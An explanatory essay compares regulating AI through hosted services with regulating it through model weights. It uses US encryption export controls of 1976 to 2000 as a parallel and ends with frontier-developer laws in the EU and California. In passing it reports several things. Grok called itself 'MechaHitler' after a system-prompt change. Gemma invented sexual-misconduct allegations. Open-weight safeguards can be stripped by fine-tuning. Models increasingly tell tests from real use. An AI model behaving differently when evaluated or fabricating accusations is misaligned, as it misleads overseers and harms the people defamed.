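# Regulating AI through hosted services or through model weights

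## Model weights, hosted services and the points where rules can apply

An artificial intelligence model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a very large file of numbers and software that calculates with them. Most people use these models through an app, while a company's computers do the calculating. Some developers publish the file itself, so anyone with suitable machines can run the model in an office or a rented data centre.

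A government that wants to limit what people do with an AI model can regulate the companies that run models and offer them to users, or the companies that train models and decide who gets the weights. The choice determines which firms the regulator deals with and what those firms can still do after something goes wrong. It also affects how easily people can get around the rule.

### From training to an answer

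A developer trains a model by running training code on a very large amount of data, such as text or images, in a data centre full of specialised chips. Training adjusts billions or, more recently, trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. The weights stay fixed after training ends. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, that the source code sets the structure of the calculation, and the weights determine what the model knows and how well it performs.

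Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is a separate job. Someone loads the weights onto chips and feeds in a request, and the inference code computes a reply. A commercial operator usually also adds its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, to the user's words, filters the request and sometimes the reply, and logs the exchange. Nobel and colleagues point out that these additions can make two products with identical weights behave very differently. Their example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 xAI changed the system prompt to encourage "politically incorrect" claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

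A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying its weights costs next to nothing. Anyone who has a copy needs hardware and electricity to run it, but nothing more from the developer.

A hosted service is a model that a provider runs on its own computers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The provider is a host, whether or not it trained the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights and closed-weight if the developer keeps them private. The deployment layer is where companies run models and offer them to users. The weights layer covers training a model and deciding whether to keep, share or publish its weights.

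### Where a law can attach

Several parties make choices between the start of a model's training and the harm a legislator wants to prevent, and a law can bind any of them.

| Point | Who would bear the duty | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Tests for dangerous abilities, reports to a regulator, safety training |
| Storage and release of weights | The developer, and the repository that distributes the file | Protection against theft, a licence before export or publication, checks on a file's origin |
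| Hosting | The company that runs the model | Identity checks, filters, logs, refusal of certain customers |
| Application | The company that builds the model into a product | Limits on the data and tools within the model's reach, human approval of risky actions |
| The user's act | The user | Liability for fraud, abuse or other misuse |

Laws on developers mostly apply at the first two points, and laws on services at hosting and the application. Ordinary criminal and civil law already covers much of what users do. All of this depends on hardware, which governments can restrict through export rules on chips. Nobel and colleagues regard hardware as the most physically controllable part of an AI system.

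With a closed model, one company often controls most of the points where rules can apply. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, guard the weights, run the service and sell the app, so a single order to one firm can reach four of the five points. Open weights split those roles among unrelated parties. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal and favours open weights, bases a theory of regulation on that split in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), arguing that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. He compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for the harm that follows.

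The principle is attractive because it gives nobody a duty they cannot perform. It is harder to defend for a model so dangerous that its release would be the last point at which anyone had meaningful control. Buytaert concedes this and would let a government block such a release, but only on clear evidence. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected that one eventually would.

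Official lists of policy options sometimes mix rules on weights with rules on hosting. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, set out possible limits on powerful open models in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The options included bans on wide distribution, export controls and licences for firms that receive weights, but also limits on access through APIs and web interfaces, which are rules on hosting.

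An older scheme sorts proposals into only two categories, regulation of development and regulation of deployment. Ostrowski (2024) set it out in *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, a primer for the Abundance Institute, an American policy group. Under development-focused rules, a nonprofit that built an image generator might need a licence or an audit before publishing it. Under deployment-focused rules, a person who used the generator to make sexual images of someone without consent would be liable. Ostrowski argued for deployment-focused rules because he expected rules on development to concentrate power in a few large companies. But "deployment" in his scheme mainly means what the user does, so a rule requiring a host to cut off a customer is hard to place in either category.

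### One model, two paths

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because people can either use it as a hosted service or download its weights. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* recounts that Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 on its own platform only. The company published the weights on 27 July. The model was close to the best closed models of that month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports a score of 67.5 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

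Users of the hosted service have an agreement with Beijing Moonshot Technology and its affiliates, the providers under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026). Requests go to the company's systems, and the company holds the conversation history. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but only for a whole account. Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing* policy allows the company to pass conversations to third parties where the law requires it. Moonshot AI's *Account suspension & appeals* allows it to block content, freeze or close accounts, and refuse or end service when users break its rules. If Moonshot discovers that K3 gives dangerous help, it can change a filter once for every user of the service, or take the model down.

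The other path is to download the weights, which for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) gives permission, free of charge, to any person who obtains a copy. Requests then stay on whatever machine runs the model, so Moonshot has no account to freeze and no log to read. The filters on its own platform do not apply, and only the safeguards it trained into the weights remain. Bengio and colleagues report that holders of open weights can remove such safeguards by fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. Moonshot can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

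Few people own machines that can hold a file that large. Dell's catalogue pairs the model with a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Most people who want K3 without Moonshot will therefore probably go to another host. Willison found seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, and most charged the same as Moonshot, 3 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and 15 dollars per million of output. Because several companies now host the model, a customer banned by one can try another.

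| | Moonshot's own service | Another host running the weights | A private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the requests | Moonshot | That host | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can refuse a user | Moonshot | That host | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can change a safeguard | Moonshot, for all its users at once | That host, for its own customers | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove it |
| Who can withdraw the model | Moonshot | That host, for its own customers | Only the holder, by deleting the file |

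Moonshot does keep one restriction on K3. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot could in principle write conditions about safeguards into those agreements, but it has no practical way to check whether a business follows them on a private copy.

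In 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a web platform where developers try out models, after Gemma invented allegations of sexual misconduct against the US senator Marsha Blackburn. *Google AI model Gemma pulled after false rape claims against US Senator* (Lacsina) reports that developers could still reach the model through an API. In a letter to Google's chief executive, published in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn wrote that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of other applications, where the removal changed nothing. She also noted that Gemini, Google's flagship hosted model, did not invent the allegation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented it. One query to a different model proves little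 about what Google could have built into Gemma's weights. She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, which Google could do for Gemini but not for the copies of Gemma on other people's machines.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" describe AI systems only roughly. Nobel and colleagues separate a system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application, and human labour. Each can be more or less open independently of the rest, which they call "differential openness". Six of the ten leading models in their survey had public weights. Only one of the six, Nvidia's Nemotron 4, came with even part of its training data, and no developer published continuing logs and performance records. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights.

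Digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed a common vocabulary with four tiers in Paris in May. "Open Source AI with Open Data" means that the weights, code and full training data are freely available under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" allows gaps in the data where sharing is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" covers only the weights and the code needed to run them, and "Weights Available AI" covers the same package under a licence that restricts use. K3, with its revenue clause, belongs in the last tier, although it is ordinarily called an open-weight model. The same is true of Meta's Llama, whose licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission.

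Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are free to all. At the first four levels, the developer holds the weights and can withdraw the model. From the fifth level on, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Nobel and colleagues would add that an open-weight model that runs only on scarce, privately owned chips is still partly closed in practice.

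### Enforceability and leakage

Enforceability is an authority's ability to make the party under a duty comply. Officials must be able to find that party, notice a breach and impose a penalty, and the party must be able to do what the rule demands. Enforcement is fairly easy against a host that has an office, a bank account and customer logs, provided that it does business within the authority's reach, but hard against someone running a private copy. If weights are published in breach of a rule, everyone can see the breach immediately, but a penalty cannot retrieve the file.

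Leakage occurs when a controlled capability reaches people the authority meant to keep it from, and it can happen without anyone breaking the rule. Google took Gemma off AI Studio, for example, but developers went on using it elsewhere. The NTIA warned in 2024 that if other countries able to build such models did not restrict their weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Buytaert argues that a release should be blocked only if doing so reduces the danger and does not simply move access to another country or channel.

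How well a rule works depends on whom it is meant to stop. Hugging Face, the repository that carries K3, could delete its copy. Bengio and colleagues judge that such removals are a significant barrier to casual misusers but a poor one to motivated people, who can find the file elsewhere. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI, cited by Nobel and colleagues, estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average, while Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. On either figure, restricting one closed model may delay the spread of its abilities by months without preventing it. That delay could still be worth having where officials care most about a head start.

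When American officials tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country between 1976 and 2000, they had to decide how valuable a delay was and to whom.

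## The export control of encryption, 1976 to 2000

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. American intelligence agencies listen to foreign communications and cannot read well-encrypted messages, so the United States restricted the export of encryption for decades. Anyone sending encryption software abroad needed permission, regardless of who would run it. Because the restriction applied to the software itself, it is the nearest historical parallel to a rule on model weights, though it may not predict how such a rule would work in practice.

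Until the 1970s governments and armies bought nearly all encryption equipment, so the export rules had little effect on ordinary businesses. Diffie and Landau (2000) describe how that changed in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data. Around the same time, academics including Whitfield Diffie published public-key cryptography, which allows two people who have never shared a secret to communicate securely over an open line. Diffie and Landau worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, so their judgments of the policy warrant more caution than their chronology.

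The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to restrain the research. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a National Research Council expert committee for Congress, describes several attempts. An NSA employee warned an engineers' society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and the talk went ahead. The agency also imposed a secrecy order, which did not last, on a Wisconsin professor's patent application. From 1980 researchers could voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency asked for few changes. Diffie and Landau argue that officials then settled for controlling deployment. No law stopped Americans from using encryption, but a company needed permission to sell it abroad.

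### Encryption on the munitions list

The State Department's authority came from the Arms Export Control Act, which *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) dates to 1976. Under the act, the department kept the US Munitions List, which included encryption alongside tanks, body armour and military radar. The list covered any "software with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". The department and the NSA even claimed control over products without encryption if users could plug in their own.

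Before 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence. Later reforms let one licence cover several buyers, but approval could still take weeks or months, and the exporter generally had to identify the customer. Diffie and Landau point out that a software company selling through layers of resellers often did not know who its customers were.

Goods with both civilian and military uses fell under a different list, at the Commerce Department, and a company could ask the State Department to move its product there. The National Research Council set out why companies wanted the move:

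| | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Usually a licence for each export | Often none needed in advance |
| Time to decide | No limit | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a barred country |
| Foreign products of the same kind | State may ignore them | Commerce must take them into account |

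The controls were looser for some uses of encryption. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, because national security officials wanted a safe financial system. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected changes to data went to the Commerce list automatically. American firms could usually get licences to use strong encryption in their own foreign offices. The controls were therefore strictest for general-purpose software that kept ordinary foreign users' messages secret.

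Senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected their ability to intercept communications to shrink in the long run whatever they did. The committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies built. Every vendor that wanted to export a product had to show it to officials.

### Forty bits

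The software industry won an exception in 1992. The NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on terms for mass-market programs. A program could move to the Commerce list if it used either of two RSA algorithms, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key, and if users could not alter the encryption. When two computers used public-key methods to agree on a key, the numbers involved could be no longer than 512 bits, a limit that caused security problems in 2015. The vendor also had to encrypt a test message with a key supplied by the State Department and return the correct result. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it probably came from political bargaining.

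A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* binary digits, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut tries them one after another, and each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran such a search on one graphics computer, which cost 83,000 dollars and tested about 830,000 keys a second. For a 40-bit key the sum is:

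2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 keys

1,099,511,627,776 keys ÷ 830,000 keys per second ≈ 1,325,000 seconds ≈ 15 days

On average an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, and the student needed 8 days. A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many values, so the same machine would have taken about 2,750 years to try them all. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken it roughly 10²⁵ years.

Attackers can also divide the work among many computers. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke the 40-bit encryption on a message from Netscape's electronic order form in 8 days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He noted that many people had access to that much computing power.

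Diffie and Landau's account of interception suggests why the NSA hesitated over encryption this weak. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. When few messages are encrypted, encryption itself marks a message as interesting, but when many are, even weakly, the equipment can no longer sort them and its storage fills up. On this account, the agency had reason to care about what ordinary people's software did by default, as well as about the strength of the best encryption available.

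### Clipper and the 56-bit offer

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls more strongly, with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each key, split into two parts, so that investigators could listen to calls. Nearly every written comment opposed the plan. The government still adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few people used it.

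Key escrow returned in 1996 as a condition of export. President Clinton's order of November 1996 moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The officials who handled these exports moved too, and Diffie and Landau report that little of substance was expected to change. During 1997 and 1998, companies could export products with 56-bit DES fairly freely, but only if they promised to develop "key recovery" systems, which would let an authorised third party obtain the key. The government had dropped the term "key escrow" because Clipper had given it a bad reputation.

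The offer ended before its two years were up. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a DES key in under three days. In September the government allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits. Diffie and Landau write that by then users around the world had come to expect 128-bit encryption, which cost no more to build or run.

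### A printed book and a disk

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon reached other countries. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

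Meanwhile MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read. The typeface made the code easy to scan back into a file. The government did not challenge the book. The source code for a later version, PGP 5.0, left the United States lawfully as printed books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned them to build an international edition.

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same distinction in court. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption methods, needed an export licence. The department said it did not. A week later he asked about a disk holding the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a "defense article" on the Munitions List.

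Karn sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him on every count. Judge Charles Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the decision to treat the disk as a defense article. On the free-speech claim, Richey assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protects source code. He found that the government was regulating the disk because it would help foreign targets encrypt their messages, not because of any idea expressed on it. Such a rule is valid if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, and Richey held that this one met both conditions.

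Karn objected that the code was already available abroad. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which a court would not examine. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. That reasoning suits a policy of delay, but the extra effort was needed only once, because one person could type or scan the code and then copy it for everyone else. According to the government's later brief to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the rules changed during the appeal, and the appeals court sent the case back in 1997.

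### The published exclusion and its exception

American export law normally exempts published material. The State Department's rules exempted information in the "public domain", but the department held that this did not cover encryption software. When the Commerce Department took over encryption controls, its general rules already exempted software that anyone could freely obtain. That exemption would have removed PGP and Karn's disk from export control if it had covered encryption.

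The department therefore wrote an exception for encryption, which the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes in detail. Encryption software lost the exemptions for publicly available material, fundamental research and products already on sale abroad. Posting it on a website counted as an export and required a licence, unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners out. Printed source code could still be exported without a licence, though the government reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan.

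### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turned any such function into an encryption system. The State Department at first told him that the program, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English all needed licences. He sued in February 1995, and by the end of August 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel had ruled against both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's.

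On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. The majority held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, set no firm deadline once a case reached the president, and allowed no review by a court.

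The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, which a computer runs directly. The unsettled status of object code bears on whether model weights are speech. In dissent, Judge T.G. Nelson argued that people mostly export encryption code to make computers do something, and that Bernstein could challenge the rules only as they applied to Snuffle.

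The ruling stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place. The government changed its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a history of the case, records that Bernstein then challenged the new rules as still too burdensome. In 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Because the 1999 opinion was withdrawn, it is not a precedent, although writers on software and free speech still quote it.

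The surviving appeals ruling came from a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that export controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. The printed chapter of his textbook could leave the country freely, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code. A district judge ruled for the government.

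In April 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That holding binds federal courts in the circuit's four states. The Sixth Circuit also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them directly. The court did not decide whether the export rules met that test, and sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new regulations.

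### What foreigners could get elsewhere

The case for the controls depended partly on whether foreign buyers had an alternative to American products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, kept a running survey of encryption products and by 30 March 1996 had counted 1,181 worldwide, including American ones. At an earlier briefing, it had told the committee of 450 products from other countries. The company collected brochures and manuals but obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products, so the survey is better evidence of what vendors advertised than of how well the products worked.

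The National Research Council committee read some of the brochures and found serious defects in the products. One British product accepted a key of a single character. Another recommended one master key for a whole organisation. The committee did not think American products of the same kind were better. It cited a magazine reviewer, not a specialist in cryptography, who used common programming tools to open protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

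The Commerce Department and the NSA published their own study in January 1996, which found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign maker. The two results are compatible, because the company counted mostly separate security products, while the government looked for programs such as word processors and browsers that encrypted as part of their normal work. A determined buyer could find the foreign security products, but most people would only ever use programs with encryption built in, and American firms dominated that market. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that officials had first denied that foreign products existed and later dismissed them as inferior.

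The committee thought both camps were partly right. The controls had clearly cut foreign sales of American encryption, and few foreign firms had filled the gap. But major powers already used their own systems, which were unbreakable in practice. American companies could also easily and lawfully avoid the rules by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which added the encryption and resold it. And the controls were not the only reason traffic abroad went unencrypted, since most Americans, who faced no restriction, did not encrypt their messages either.

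Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and critics of the policy had expected the committee to side with the government. It concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that products using DES should be easy to export. The U.S. Department of Commerce later reported that the encryption controls achieved their purpose, which it defined as denying exports that would harm national security or foreign policy. By that definition, a control can succeed even if every foreign target has strong encryption from another source.

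### The January 2000 rule

Congress was losing patience with the controls by 1999, when the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, a bill to loosen them, passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. That September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would change the regulations itself. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation, but one that let the government keep control it would have lost under a new statute.

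The rule of 14 January 2000 largely abandoned key length as the test. Companies could export "retail" products, those sold widely and in volume without tailoring to the customer, after a single government review that was supposed to take 30 days. Many other products could be sold to commercial buyers, but sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. Equipment for protecting large communications networks, the NSA's main targets, did not count as retail. After the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners that June, the United States dropped the licence requirement for the same countries.

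The rules were most lenient for published source code. Anyone could post it on the internet without an export licence after notifying the Commerce Department, even if commercial users had to pay for it, but granting a paid licence to a foreign customer still required approval. This exemption remains in force, and since 2021 only publishers of non-standard cryptography have had to notify the department. Unpublished encryption remains on the Commerce Department's control list.

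Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat besides the politics. Online commerce needed encryption, and the internet made software harder to contain. Volunteers in several countries were writing open-source programs, so there was often no single manufacturer to license. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheap commercial software, and the export rules were discouraging companies from making it secure. The courts also had some influence, because a loss in the Bernstein rehearing could have brought the question to the Supreme Court.

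### Strong encryption for some, weak defaults for most

By the late 1990s people who wanted strong encryption could download PGP, buy a foreign product or, with a government's resources, build their own. The National Research Council estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software. It also thought that large companies would avoid software without a reputable vendor, and that people use a separate security program less often than encryption built into the software they already have.

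Encryption in ordinary products stayed weak for years, in the United States as well as abroad. American software firms made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product cost far more than writing the second one. Netscape did maintain two versions of its browser. The version sold in shops used keys of up to 128 bits, while the download, which foreigners could reach, was limited to 40. Most American users had the weaker version because downloading was so much easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Domestic customers could replace it, but the committee expected that many would not.

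Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, counting from the start of the Cold War. That is plausible if the policy aimed to keep most of the world's traffic readable, but much less plausible if it aimed to deny strong encryption to a hostile government. Most of the harm fell on people who used whatever software came with their computers.

### FREAK and Logjam

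The export settings also outlasted the rule that required them. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website's server a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the server picks one. In the 1990s the system's designers included "export" methods, with short encryption keys and the 512-bit limit on key exchange, so that strong and weakened products could communicate. Many servers still accepted these methods after 2000, when there was little reason to keep them.

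In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". An attacker between the browser and the server, for example on a public wireless network, could change the browser's opening message to request an export method. The server would answer with a 512-bit RSA key. The browser should have refused this key, which it had not asked for, but a bug in the software behind Safari, Internet Explorer and Android's browser led it to accept. The attacker could then break the key within hours, for about 100 dollars of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic. Many servers reused the same short key, so one break could expose many connections. The NSA's public website was among those at risk.

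Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, in its use of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In this method, the two sides work out a shared secret using a large public prime number. The server signed the numbers it sent but not its choice of method, so even a bug-free browser could not tell that an attacker had switched the connection to export grade. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break a connection that used it in about a minute. Browser makers responded by refusing such short primes, and server operators switched off the export methods.

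## Duties placed on the companies that train models

Recent AI laws apply mostly to the company that trained the model, whereas the encryption rules applied to a product regardless of who made it. The AI laws require the company to publish its safety plans, test the model, protect the weights and report accidents. Training a frontier model takes so much money and hardware that only a few companies in the world can do it, so a regulator can contact all of them. It is hard to define those companies so that the law covers the dangerous models without burdening the many firms that train small ones.

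### Compute, money or ability

Most of these laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For a language model of the usual design, a good estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Each weight takes part in about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out a correction. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens:

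6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

European law sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, and American laws mostly use 10²⁶. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the American threshold.

A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, so a duty can begin early. But better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, about a third of the European threshold, yet the model was close to the best available when it was released in December 2024. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, makes compute an even less reliable measure of ability, because the count normally leaves out the compute used to train the first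 model. A model can also perform better if it spends longer reasoning about each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Finally, a developer that wants to avoid the law can stay just below the threshold, and outsiders have little means of checking its figures.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier developers, let officials raise its training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ by regulation but not lower it. Officials had to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when raising the threshold, yet such advances are a reason to lower it, since they allow smaller training runs to produce models with dangerous abilities.

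Company size is harder to disguise, because revenue and spending appear in audited accounts. The same text defined a "large frontier developer" as a company that had trained a frontier model and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It counted affiliates together so that a company could not avoid the definition by splitting up. Congressman Scott Franklin, quoted in Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, praised this approach for leaving startups alone. But a company had to meet both financial conditions, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would not qualify. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product. Company size is also a poor measure of the risk from a small team that adds a dangerous capability to another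 developer's open weights.

A test of what the model can do addresses the underlying concern most directly, but it is also the hardest to apply, because nobody knows the result until training is well under way and the developer usually runs the tests. The developer can choose easy tests, or miss an ability that a more skilled user would bring out with better prompts and tools. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be.

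Legislators have mostly combined compute with money:

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Company threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵, or designation by the European Commission | None | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
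| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Since revised |

### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

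Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model nonetheless does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

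The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. A company that signs it gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, covering at least the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first report of an incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident, and the limit for a theft of weights is 5 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

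Open models get a partial exemption. A provider that publishes the weights and a description of the model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models whose licences restrict users by scale, which would seem to rule out Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of its revenue clause. The exemption therefore mainly helps publishers of smaller models.

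Anyone who modifies a model can legally become its provider. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company would take on the provider's duties only if it used more than 10²⁵ operations to modify it. This protects the many businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also leaves out anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, because doing so takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

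The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

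### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure than on approval. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These large developers must follow their own frameworks, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement about them.

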